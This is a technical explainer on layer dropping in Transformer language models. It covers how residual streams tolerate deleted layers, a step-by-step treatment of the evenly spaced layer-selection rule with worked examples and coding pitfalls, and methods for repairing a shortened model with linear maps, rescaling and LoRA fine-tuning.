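# Layer Dropping in Transformers: Choosing Which Layers to Keep, How Many, and What the Shortened Copy Reveals

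## What a Transformer layer does and why a model can run without some of them

Layer dropping, which many papers call depth pruning, makes a trained language model smaller. An engineer deletes some of the layers from a trained Transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, and connects the rest. The shortened model runs faster and needs less memory than the original, but it usually predicts text less well. How much worse it gets depends on which layers the engineer removed, how many, and what they did afterwards to repair the model.

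In many older neural networks, removing a middle layer disrupts every layer after it. A Transformer can still work with some layers removed because each layer adds to a running total instead of replacing it.

### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, or vector, assigned to that token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. At the top, an output head turns the last vector into one score for every entry in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

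Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can take in information from a noun a few words back. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design with a shortcut around each part that adds the part's input to its output. Vectors must have the same length to be added, so the embedding and every part of every layer produced vectors of 512 numbers. Larger models use longer vectors, but the length normally stays the same across layers.

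Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any height in the stack it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers below. For layer number $l$ the rule is

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1})$$

Here $h_{l-1}$ is the vector that comes in, $f_l(h_{l-1})$ is the update that the layer computes from it, and $h_l$ is what goes on to the next layer. The function $f_l$ covers both parts, attention and MLP. (The 2017 design also rescaled the vector after each addition. The formula fits later models better, since they rescale the input to each part and leave the stream itself alone.)

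### Deleting the middle layer of three

Suppose a model has three layers, a stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two words, "tea" and "coffee". In the final vector, the first number is the score for "tea" and the second is the score for "coffee". The output head raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. The current token has the embedding (3, 2).

| Step | Full model | Layer 2 deleted |
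|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Layer 1 adds half of the second number to the first | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Layer 2 adds a quarter of the first number to the second | (4, 3) | absent |
| Layer 3 adds a fifth of the second number to the first | (4.6, 3) | (4.4, 2) |
| Probability of "tea" | 83% | 92% |
| Probability of "coffee" | 17% | 8% |

The model still runs without layer 2 because layer 3 takes two numbers as input and still gets two. The second number in the final vector is lower by 1, the amount layer 2 would have added. The first is lower by 0.2 because layer 3 computed a smaller update from (4, 2) than it would have from (4, 3).

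In a real model, the knock-on effect is the worrying one. Training set layer 3's weights, the numbers that define its computation, using only streams that contained layer 2's update, and removing layer 2 takes that update away. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) work through the same algebra in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* and expect such a mismatch to be very damaging in general. The mismatch also spreads, because every layer above the gap gets a changed input.

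Deleting layers takes almost no work. In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, Gromov and colleagues define a new list of layers that leaves out the unwanted ones. Even a Transformer with no layers can run. Elhage and colleagues consider one in which the embedding goes straight to the output head, so it can only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Being able to run is therefore no evidence that a shortened model is any good.

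### Why the damage is often small

Writing out the update rule for all $L$ layers gives one long sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + \dots + f_L(h_{L-1})$$

The terms in the sum depend on each other, as the toy model shows, so losing one can matter even when there are many. Gromov and colleagues argue that deletion can still work where the stream changes slowly from layer to layer. If $h_l$ is nearly equal to $h_{l-1}$, the layer above the gap receives nearly the input it had in training, and both kinds of error stay small.

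The first striking evidence came from image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a network of 54 blocks with the same kind of additive shortcut, then deleted single blocks without retraining. This made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that shrink the image. When they removed any one layer from VGG, an older 15-layer design without shortcuts, its accuracy fell to chance. They attribute the difference to the number of routes from input to output. Shortcuts let data go through each block or around it, so three blocks give eight routes, and deleting one block leaves four intact. VGG has only one route, which deleting any layer breaks.

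*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) warns that a layer is not necessarily idle just because its input and output look alike. When each update is small relative to the stream, neighbouring vectors will be similar whatever the layer computes, because the shortcut carries the old vector along. In the toy model, the vectors before and after layer 2, (4, 2) and (4, 3), have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction, yet deleting that layer halves the probability of "coffee".

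### Measuring what is lost

The *retention rate* is the fraction of layers eligible for removal that are kept. Deleting 8 layers from a 32-layer model gives a rate of 75% if all 32 were eligible. If the engineer had ruled out removing the first two and last two layers, only 28 were eligible, and the rate is 20 out of 28, or about 71%.

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts a text. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the standard definition, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to each actual token $x_i$ given the tokens before it:

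$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. If "tea" comes next 83% of the time in the toy case, the full model has a perplexity of 1.57 and the shortened one 1.63. A test that compared only the models' top-ranked words would not detect this difference, since both models rank "tea" first.

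*Fidelity* is how closely the shortened model reproduces the original's outputs, right or wrong. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguishes it from generalization, which is how well a model predicts new data, and the two can differ widely. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement with the original model correlated only weakly with task performance in the language models it examined. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a small model behaves like the large one it came from.

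*Calibration data* is a small set of texts that an engineer runs through the model to score its layers or to fit a repair. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) chose layers using only 16 passages of 256 tokens each. A few methods need no calibration data. The one in *Forward-Free LLM Depth Pruning via Weight Redundancy* (2026), for example, looks for redundancy in the stored weights alone.

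In *zero-shot* testing, the model is given a task with no training on that task and no solved examples in the prompt. *Fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Distillation* trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities or internal vectors of a larger one, the teacher. Engineers often use fine-tuning or distillation to repair a model after dropping layers.

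### How it differs from other compression

Quantization keeps every layer and weight but stores the weights with fewer bits. Many chips support it, according to the survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), though accuracy suffers at low precision. *Unifying Depth and Width Pruning for LLMs via Binary Knapsack Optimization* (Goel, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) notes that speed does not improve in proportion to the memory saved, because the architecture stays the same.

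Pruning single weights sets scattered entries in the model's matrices to zero. A model can lose many weights this way and stay accurate, but it runs little faster on ordinary hardware, which is built for full matrices. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) adds that the computer must store the position of each weight, which reduces the memory saved. Width pruning instead makes each layer narrower, for example by removing some of the neurons in each MLP, and keeps the number of layers the same.

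Su and colleagues describe a model with dropped layers as a shorter model of the same architecture. It runs on the same software as the original, with no special code. Dynamic methods instead keep all the layers and skip some of them token by token.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, timed these approaches against each other on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. With half of the model nominally removed, they measured the following:

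| Method | Speed-up in generating text | Perplexity (full model 7.54) | Average accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping layers | 1.91× | 33.93 | 30.3% |
| Width pruning | 1.70× | 19.80 | 26.1% |
| Low-rank approximation (smaller matrices in place of each large one) | 1.46× | 15.44 | 19.8% |
| Single weights, in a regular pattern that the chip supports | 1.14× | 11.45 | 10.7% |
| Skipping layers token by token | 1.10× | 13.14 | 15.4% |

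Layer dropping comes close to the ideal doubling of speed, but at this depth of cut it loses the most quality of the five methods. It compares better at 25%, where Hu and colleagues found an accuracy gap of 10.6% for layer dropping and 12.6% for width pruning. Skipping layers dynamically at that level had a smaller gap of 3.9%, but generation was slower than in the full model.

*Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (2026) compared layer dropping with narrowing on two robot-control models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, using the same repair procedure for both kinds of pruning. Dropping layers gave speed-ups of 1.31 to 1.66 times, against 1.14 to 1.18 for narrowing, but narrowing had a higher task success rate at every size. Before repair, one of the models failed every task at all three depths of layer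 dropping, while a narrowed version with a 45% reduction still succeeded 54.4% of the time.

Longer retraining may close much of the gap between layer dropping and width pruning. In *Compression Trinity* (2026), preliminary training curves for Llama and Gemma models showed no significant difference between the two, even though the set-up favoured width pruning by leaving the attention parts whole. Another drawback of layer dropping is that it gives only coarse control over model size. Each deletion from a 32-layer model removes about 3% of the stack, so an engineer can't hit an arbitrary memory target exactly. Goel and colleagues therefore remove large components first and then trim the MLPs to reach the target size.

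### Three reasons to drop layers

Most people who drop layers want a faster or smaller model. Su and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.3 times after removing a quarter of the layers and 1.55 times after removing three eighths. Removing 24 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers shrank the model from 53.8 to 35.6 gigabytes, small enough to fit on one 48-gigabyte graphics processor. Companies use layer dropping in released products, usually combined with other methods. Mistral made the three models in *Ministral 3* (2026) from a parent with 24 billion weights by removing layers, narrowing the rest and distilling after each cut. The models have 40, 34 and 26 layers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the largest scored 79.4 and the smallest 70.7, compared with 81.0 for the parent.

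For this purpose, any repair is welcome and higher quality is always better, but the best choice of layers depends on which abilities matter. When Su and colleagues chose layers so that perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed low, two of their models dropped to between 24% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Removing a quarter of the layers from the deep end instead left the same two models at 67.1% and 68.4%.

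A company may also want a shortened copy to give to an outsider. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) describes a scheme in which a customer trains a few of the model's real layers around such a copy without ever seeing the full model. The copy must resemble the layers it replaces closely enough to guide that training, but not so closely that the customer no longer needs the original. Repairing the copy to bring it closer to the original, which is useful when the goal is speed, can therefore defeat the purpose here.

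Researchers also delete layers to study the original model rather than to produce a smaller one. Gromov and colleagues reason that if a model answers factual questions just as well without a layer, that layer's weights were not necessary for storing the facts. The most harmful deletion may be the most informative. Repair needs more caution here than in the other two cases, because further training can teach the remaining layers to do the missing layer's work and so hide what it contributed.

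## Choosing evenly spaced layers: the rule, step by step

An engineer who knows how many layers to keep can take evenly spaced layers from the bottom of the stack to the top, without examining the model. Shleifer and Rush (2020), in *Pre-trained Summarization Distillation*, shortened news-summarising models this way and called the chosen layers "maximally spaced". Xiao and colleagues give a similar rule as a short algorithm, which they use to make the copies that a model owner hands to outsiders. The arithmetic is simple but easy to get wrong, and some published descriptions contradict themselves.

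### The rule

Number the layers that are eligible for removal from 0 to $m-1$, and let $k$ be the number to keep. The first step is to compute a stride:

$$\text{stride} = \frac{m-1}{k-1}$$

The layers to keep are then those with the indices

$$i_j = \lfloor j \times \text{stride} \rfloor, \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, k-1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

The stride is the average distance from one kept layer to the next. Layers 0 and $m-1$ are $m-1$ steps apart, and $k$ kept layers have $k-1$ gaps between them, so the stride is $(m-1)/(k-1)$. This keeps both ends, since $j=0$ gives index 0 and $j=k-1$ gives index $m-1$. Dividing $m$ by $k$ instead would lose the top end. With 44 eligible layers and 16 to keep, that stride would be 2.75 and the last kept index would be 41, so layers 42 and 43 would be dropped.

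Xiao and colleagues found that keeping the first and last eligible layers helped. A likely reason is the mismatch described in the previous section. No layers are missing below the first eligible layer, so it gets the same input as in training. The layers above the cut region still take their input from the last eligible layer, although that layer's own input has changed.

In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) cut a 16-layer language model down to various random sets of eight layers. For each layer, they averaged the perplexity of 20 shortened models without it, and found that the input and output layers mattered most. This supports the rule only indirectly, because the scheme of Xiao and colleagues excludes the model's real first and last layers from removal.

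### Two models worked by hand

GPT-2-XL has 48 layers. Xiao and colleagues reserve two at each end as the adapter, the part that the customer trains, which leaves 44 eligible layers. They keep 16 of these. The stride is 43/15, or about 2.867, and its first few multiples are 0, 2.87, 5.73, 8.60 and 11.47. Rounding all sixteen down gives

0, 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20, 22, 25, 28, 31, 34, 37, 40, 43.

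These numbers are relative to the first eligible layer, which is layer 2 of the full model, so adding 2 to each gives the positions in the full model: 2, 4, 7, 10 and so on up to 45. The customer's copy consists of layers 0 and 1, these sixteen layers, and layers 46 and 47.

The spacing is not perfectly even, because the exact spacing is 2.867 but layer positions are whole numbers. Most of the kept layers are three apart, but layers 0 and 2 are two apart, as are layers 20 and 22. The second short gap occurs because rounding down moves 20.07 by only 0.07, to 20, but moves 22.93 by 0.93, to 22. The number of gaps of each size can be calculated in advance. Dividing 43 by 15 gives 2 with remainder 13, so there are thirteen gaps of three and two gaps of two. Each gap of three deletes two layers and each gap of two deletes one, for a total of 28.

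OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, has 24 layers. Reserving two at each end leaves 20 eligible, of which Xiao and colleagues keep 8. The stride is therefore 19/7, or about 2.714.

| $j$ | $j$ × stride | Index kept | Position in full model | Layers deleted just before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.71 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.43 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 8.14 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 10.86 | 10 | 12 | 1 |
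| 5 | 13.57 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| 6 | 16.29 | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| 7 | 19 | 19 | 21 | 2 |

Rounding down is a convention, and other people's "evenly spaced" layers may differ from these. BART, one of the models that Shleifer and Rush shortened, has a 12-layer encoder that reads the article and a 12-layer decoder that writes the summary. They cut the decoder to three layers. Even spacing puts the middle one at 5.5, so the floor rule gives 0, 5 and 11. They kept 0, 6 and 11, but added that 0, 5 and 11 might have worked just as well. For a six-layer translation decoder, they rounded 2.5 down and kept 0, 2 and 5. Reproducing a shortened model therefore requires the actual list of layers, since "uniform" can describe more than one choice.

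The smallest $k$ the formula allows is 2, which gives a stride of $m-1$ and keeps only the first and last layers. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) did this to the speech recogniser Whisper in *Distil-Whisper*, keeping the 1st and 32nd of its 32 decoder layers and then retraining the shortened model at length.

### What fraction is left?

Xiao and colleagues write the GPT-2-XL arrangement as 2-16-2, meaning two adapter layers at the bottom, 16 layers in the emulator (the compressed stand-in for the private middle layers), and two adapter layers at the top. The notation covers only the shortened copy, so readers also need to know which model it came from to calculate the retention rate.

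Even with the name, there are two possible rates. For GPT-2-XL, 16 of the 44 eligible layers remain, or 36%. But the copy as a whole has 20 layers out of 48, which is 42%. The four language models in *Offsite-Tuning* compare as follows:

| Model | Notation | Layers in full model | Eligible | Share of eligible layers kept | Share of whole model kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 2-16-2 | 48 | 44 | 36% | 42% |
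| OPT-1.3B | 2-8-2 | 24 | 20 | 40% | 50% |
| OPT-6.7B | 2-18-2 | 32 | 28 | 64% | 69% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 2-12-2 | 30 | 26 | 46% | 53% |

The whole-model figure is always higher because the reserved layers count as kept. The difference is largest when the model is shallow or a large share of the layers is dropped. It is ten points for OPT-1.3B but under five for OPT-6.7B.

Whisper is a more extreme case. Gandhi and colleagues kept 2 of the 32 decoder layers (about 6%) but copied all 32 encoder layers. The shortened model therefore has 34 of the original 64 layers (53%) and 756 million of the original 1,550 million weights (49%). How drastic the cut seems depends on which of these percentages a reader sees.

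### FedBiOT and the meaning of beta

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedBiOT*, adapt offsite-tuning to a setting where several data owners train together without pooling their data. Their routine for shortening the model, LayerExtract, takes three inputs: a model with $n$ layers, an adapter size $s$ and a fraction $\beta$. It works like this:

1. Reserve the last $s$ layers as the adapter. The other $n-s$ layers are eligible.
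2. Set the number to keep at $k = \lfloor \beta(n-s) \rfloor$.
3. Compute the stride $(n-s-1)/(k-1)$ and keep layers $\lfloor j \times \text{stride} \rfloor$, exactly as before.

The whole adapter sits at the output end here, so the first eligible layer is also the first layer of the model, and the indices don't need to be shifted.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B, a 32-layer model. With a two-layer adapter and 24 of the other 30 layers kept, the stride is 29/23, or about 1.26. The rule drops layers 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 and 28, no two of which are adjacent.

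Wu and colleagues use $\beta$ inconsistently. Their text defines it as the fraction of layers *kept*, which the second step requires because it multiplies by $\beta$. But they also call it the "dropout rate", which suggests the fraction removed, and their experiments use it that way. In their results, $\beta = 0.0$ is the full model. At $\beta = 0.2$ they list 24 remaining layers for the two-layer adapter and 22 for the four-layer one, which is what removing a fifth of the eligible layers would leave, whereas the routine as printed would keep 6 and 5.

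The other value they tested, 0.5, gives the same result under both readings, so a programmer who checked only that value would not notice the difference. To match the reported experiments, the second step should use $1-\beta$ instead of $\beta$.

### Mistakes in code

If only one layer is kept ($k=1$), the stride's denominator is zero, so the program needs a special case. Even spacing doesn't determine which layer to keep. Shleifer and Rush kept layer 0 of BART's decoder after finding that it worked better than layer 11.

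Hugging Face's *create student model* (2023), a script for making shortened Whisper models, implicitly makes the other choice. It calls a library function to generate evenly spaced whole numbers, then overwrites the last one with the index of the final layer. If the list has only one number, that number is overwritten, so the script keeps only the top layer. The choice preferred for BART may not carry over to Whisper, but an engineer who requests one layer should know which layer the script keeps.

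Rounding error can make the program drop the last layer. Computers normally store fractions in binary with a limited number of digits. When $m=16$ and $k=12$, the stride is 15/11, but the stored value is slightly too small, and multiplying it by 11 gives 14.999999999999998 instead of 15. This rounds down to 14, so the program deletes layer 15, which the rule is supposed to keep. Nothing crashes, because a Transformer still runs with the wrong layers. The same error can shift a choice in the middle of the stack by one place wherever the exact product is a whole number.

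The cure is to multiply before dividing and to use whole numbers throughout:

$$i_j = \left\lfloor \frac{j\,(m-1)}{k-1} \right\rfloor$$

In Python this is `j * (m - 1) // (k - 1)`. For the last layer in the example, it computes 165 divided by 11, which is exactly 15. The overwriting step in the Hugging Face script also ensures that the last layer is kept. The careless version happens to select the right layers for GPT-2-XL and OPT-1.3B, so testing on those two models would not expose the bug.

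The formula's indices start from the first eligible layer. If an engineer forgot to add 2 for GPT-2-XL, the emulator would include layer 0, which is already in the adapter, and would stop at layer 43 instead of 45. Layer numbering also differs between papers. In a 12-layer stack, "layer 11" is the top layer for Shleifer and Rush, who count from 0, but the second from the top in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues, 2020), which counts from 1.

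If $k$ is larger than $m$, the stride falls below 1 and some indices appear twice. Checking that $k$ lies between 2 and $m$ prevents both this repetition and the division by zero.

### Misleading numbers and names

In *Offsite-Tuning*, Xiao and colleagues write that they cut BLOOM-7.1B's 16 middle layers to 12, but the 16 is wrong. They list the model as having 30 layers and reserve two at each end, which leaves 26 in the middle. The correct indices for 12 layers out of 26 are 0, 2, 4, 6, 9, 11, 13, 15, 18, 20, 22 and 25. The shortened copy has 16 layers in total (2 + 12 + 2), which may be where the error came from.

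The emulator kept 46% of the eligible layers, but taking the 16 at face value would put the figure at 75%. It would also mean running the program with $m=16$ and $k=12$, the pair that makes floating-point code drop the last layer.

The name "LayerDrop" is confusing for a different reason. Fan and colleagues coined it for a training method that skips random layers at each step so that the finished network works better when layers are missing. Xiao and colleagues use "Uniform Layer-drop" for a non-random rule that selects layers from a model that has already finished ordinary training. "Dropout", the word Wu and colleagues use, also usually refers to something random during training.

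The rate at which layers are dropped during training is also different from the fraction removed afterward. Fan and colleagues trained with a LayerDrop rate of 0.2 in all their main experiments, and then often removed half of the layers. They succeeded in removing layers without any repair, but the same removal gave poor results on models with ordinary training.

### Why not just take every other layer?

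Deleting every second layer is similar to choosing evenly spaced layers, and for some models it keeps nearly the same layers. Fan and colleagues' "Every Other" strategy removes a fraction $p$ of the layers by deleting each one whose depth is a multiple of $\lfloor 1/p \rfloor$. At $p=0.5$, that means every multiple of 2.

In a 16-layer model with depths numbered from 0 to 15, the formula deletes layers 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 14, which removes the input layer. If the depths are numbered from 1 to 16, it deletes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16, which removes the output layer. Strict alternation through an even number of layers always removes either the first or the last layer. Uniform selection of 8 layers from 16, numbered from 0, keeps both by choosing 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 15. It keeps every other layer up to 12, then skips 13 and 14 to include the last one.

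The formula also works for only a few fractions. For $p=0.4$, it deletes every second layer, which removes half of the model instead of 40%. For any $p$ above 0.5, $\lfloor 1/p \rfloor$ is 1, and since every depth is a multiple of 1, the formula deletes every layer. Uniform selection can cut GPT-2-XL's middle from 44 layers to 16, a 64% reduction, but this formula can't.

Sajjad and colleagues alternate differently, working down from the top of the stack until they have deleted enough layers. To remove four layers out of 12, they delete 5, 7, 9 and 11 or 6, 8, 10 and 12, so layers 1 to 4 always survive. Uniform selection would delete 3, 6, 9 and 11 in the same numbering, extending the deletions into the lower part of the model. Xiao and colleagues cite this study for layer dropping, and Wu and colleagues cite it for "uniform layer dropout", but its five strategies do not include even spacing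 over the whole stack. The "maximally spaced" layers of Shleifer and Rush are a closer precedent for uniform selection.

### What even spacing has going for it

The rule needs only two whole numbers, $m$ and $k$, and anyone who knows them can recompute the list. It requires no calibration data, scoring run or threshold tuning. It also returns exactly the number of layers the engineer asked for, which some scoring methods do not. For example, Sajjad and colleagues tried deleting layers whose input and output had a cosine similarity above a threshold. Thresholds above 0.95 selected no layers for deletion, while thresholds below 0.9 selected more than half of the network.

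Uniform selection also avoids deleting long runs of layers. When 28 of 44 layers are removed and both ends stay, the deletions must fit into the 15 gaps between the kept layers, so at least one gap must lose two or more. Uniform selection never removes more than two in a row. For every $m$ and $k$, it makes the longest deleted run as short as possible when both ends are kept. Removing 28 layers as one contiguous block would instead leave the next layer with a stream missing 28 consecutive updates. Fan and colleagues found that removing consecutive chunks was harmful in their models, especially when the chunk was the whole first or last half.

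Keeping the gaps short means having more of them, though. In the GPT-2-XL emulator, every kept layer after the first sits directly above a deletion, so 15 layers get their input from a layer that was not originally below them. Deleting one contiguous block creates only one such mismatch. Sajjad and colleagues hoped that fine-tuning would let the model recover from these mismatches, and an engineer who plans no further training has less reason to accept 15 of them. The rule also does not account for what the layers do, so even if one layer is far more important than its neighbours, whether it is kept depends only on its position in the stack and on $m$ and $k$.

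## Repairing the model after layers are removed

When layers are removed, the stream entering the next remaining layer lacks their updates, and its entries are usually too small as well. *Prune&Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of these entries before and after each layer of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Every layer made them larger on average, and the biggest increase, over 70%, was in the early layers.

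Current models rescale the input to each sublayer, so a residual stream with the right direction but the wrong size produces the same update as before. If the stream is too small, however, the update makes up too large a share of the sum when the layer adds it to the stream.

Repairs range from correcting the residual stream at the point where layers were removed, which takes the least compute and finishes in seconds or minutes, to retraining all the remaining layers on billions of tokens, which takes the most.

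### Fitting a linear map

*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) replaces a block of adjacent layers with a single matrix. Suppose we delete the $n$ layers above layer $i$. Layer $i$ outputs $y + m$, where $y$ is the vector in the residual stream after attention and $m is the update the MLP adds. In the full model, the next $n$ layers would turn this output into $h_{i+n}$. The repair multiplies $m$ by a matrix $T$ that brings $y + mT$ as close as possible to $h_{i+n}$.

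To find $T$, the engineer runs the full model over calibration texts and records $m$, $y$ and $h_{i+n}$ at every token. Stacking these vectors as the rows of three matrices $M$, $Y$ and $H$ gives a least-squares problem:

$$T^* = \arg\min_T \; \lVert MT + Y - H \rVert_2^2$$

The double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squares of all entries. Setting the derivative with respect to $T$ to zero gives $M^\top (MT + Y - H) = 0$, where $M^\top$ is $M$ with its rows and columns swapped. Solving for $T$ gives

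$$T^* = (M^\top M)^{-1} M^\top (H - Y)$$

Here is a case with a stream of two numbers and three calibration tokens:

| Token | $m$ | $y$ | Plain deletion, $y + m$ | Target, $h_{i+n}$ | Repaired, $y + mT$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (3.2, 1.4) | (3.3, 1.4) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 4) | (1.1, 4.0) | (1.2, 4.0) |
| C | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | (3.6, 3.4) | (3.5, 3.4) |

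The two matrices in the formula and the result are

$$M^\top M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M^\top (H-Y) = \begin{pmatrix} 2.8 & 1.8 \\ 1.7 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad T^* = \begin{pmatrix} 1.3 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The total squared error falls from 0.73 to 0.03. It can't reach zero, because no single matrix fits all three tokens exactly.

The map needs no storage of its own. The last step of an MLP multiplies its internal activations $a$ by a stored matrix $W$, called the down-projection, so $m = aW$. It follows that $mT = (aW)T = a(WT)$, and the engineer can compute $WT$ once and save it in place of $W$. For example:

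$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{becomes} \quad WT = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.4 \\ 0.4 & 2.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If token C has the activations (1, 0), the old matrix gives (1, 1) and the new one gives (1.5, 1.4). Both matrices hold four numbers, so the repaired model has the same size and speed as the unrepaired one.

The map is not applied to $y$ because $y$ passes through the shortcut, which has no weights the map could be folded into. Shopkhoev and colleagues also tried a separate map for the whole stream. It lowered perplexity from 15.9 to 13.5 with a quarter of Llama 3 8B removed, but it adds 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million.

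### How much the map recovers

Shopkhoev and colleagues tested several kinds of map on Llama 3 8B Instruct after removing a quarter of it. They measured perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests:

| Repair | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, nothing removed | 3.1 | 70% |
| None | 2,217 | 58% |
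| Rotation or reflection only | 701 | 60% |
| Separate scaling of each entry | 89 | 62% |
| Any matrix, by least squares | 21 | 62% |
| Any matrix, by cosine distance | 16 | 63% |

The last row uses the same kind of matrix but fits it to match direction instead of to minimize squared error. This fit has no closed-form solution, so a program has to find the matrix by repeated small steps.

Most of the improvement comes from scaling, which fits the finding that the residual stream is too small at the join. The map cuts perplexity more than a hundredfold but adds only about five points of accuracy. Shopkhoev and colleagues describe the best result as 91% of the original performance, but that is generous because guessing would score about 37.5% on these six tests. The repaired model keeps about 80% of the full model's advantage over guessing.

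Su and colleagues independently confirmed that the map matters. When they removed layers chosen to suit this repair but left out the map, perplexity was on average four times as high as with it, and 15 times as high in the worst case. They also found that the repair changes which layers are best to remove.

The map works on each token separately, so it can't replace the deleted attention parts, which moved information between tokens. It also works less well as more layers are removed. In one series of tests by Shopkhoev and colleagues, average accuracy was 64.6% with an eighth of the model removed, 60.7% with a quarter, 51.0% with three eighths and 38.6% with half, which is barely better than guessing. Larger models lose less accuracy. With a quarter removed, a Llama model with 70 billion weights kept 97% of its score and one with 1 billion kept 88%.

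When the removed layers leave several gaps, each gap needs its own map, and each map is built on the assumption that the rest of the network is intact. When Su and colleagues repaired Gemma-3-4B after deleting layers chosen for a model without repair, perplexity rose from 46.7 to 50.6. This is a concern for evenly spaced selection, which leaves many small gaps. When Shopkhoev and colleagues removed eight layers from Llama 3 8B, perplexity was 21 with one map, 16 with four and 38 with eight. On a Mistral model, however, eight maps did better than one.

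### Choosing the calibration text

For a stream of 4,096 numbers, $T$ is a matrix with 16.8 million entries. As a rule of thumb, Shopkhoev and colleagues recommend about one token per entry, or 16,000 samples of 1,024 tokens each. Each token supplies 4,096 equations, so 4,096 sufficiently varied tokens would be enough to determine the matrix, but more tokens make it depend less on the particular sample. Reducing the number of samples from 8,000 to 1,000 left accuracy unchanged but raised perplexity from 16 to 25.

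If the calibration tokens are too alike, $M^\top M$ has no usable inverse. Su and colleagues avoid this by adding a ridge term, a small penalty on large entries of $T$.

The type of calibration text matters more than the amount. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the least-squares map reached 62% accuracy when calibrated on instructions and answers but only 56% when calibrated on ordinary web pages. Calibrating on model-generated answers gave better perplexity but slightly lower accuracy.

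### Simpler and stronger relatives

*Prune&Comp* calculates one number for each deleted layer: the average ratio of the stream's size after the layer to its size before. It multiplies the embeddings and the final attention and MLP matrices in every earlier layer by this number, so this repair also adds no weights. With 5 of LLaMA-3-8B's 32 layers removed, average perplexity on three text collections was 14.6 instead of 28.7. Scaling accounts for only part of this improvement, because the method also uses the corrected model to choose the next layer to delete.

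One scale factor doesn't suit every token. The vectors of some tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, have a few entries above 1,000. *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) presents LinearPatch, which applies a rotation to spread these extremes over all the entries, scales each entry, and then rotates the vector back. The three steps combine into one matrix, which stays in the model as an added component where the layers were removed. After 9 of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 layers were removed, scaling alone reduced average perplexity from 56.1 to 33.7, and adding the rotation reduced it to 30.3. The full model scored 11.7. Other methods use low-rank maps, which have fewer parameters than a full matrix.

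### Brief fine-tuning

If the map isn't enough, the next option is to train the shortened model for a short time. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this cheaper by freezing each stored matrix $W$ and training a correction to it:

$$W' = W + AB$$

Here $A$ is tall and narrow and $B$ is short and wide. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the shorter side of both $A$ and $B$ is 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, the engineer adds $AB$ to $W$, so the model doesn't grow. Wu and colleagues report that a LoRA module for LLaMA-2 has 0.13 million weights, compared with 202 million in a whole layer.

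LoRA doesn't clearly restore more of the model's performance than a well-fitted map. In a comparison on LLaMA-2-7B with a quarter of the layers removed, the block deletion of Gromov and colleagues followed by LoRA kept 90.3% of the full model's score. The ReplaceMe map kept 89.9% when fitted by least squares and 92.5% when fitted by cosine distance, and neither version required training. Shopkhoev and colleagues, who made the comparison, took the LoRA figure from another team's paper, so this wasn't a controlled test.

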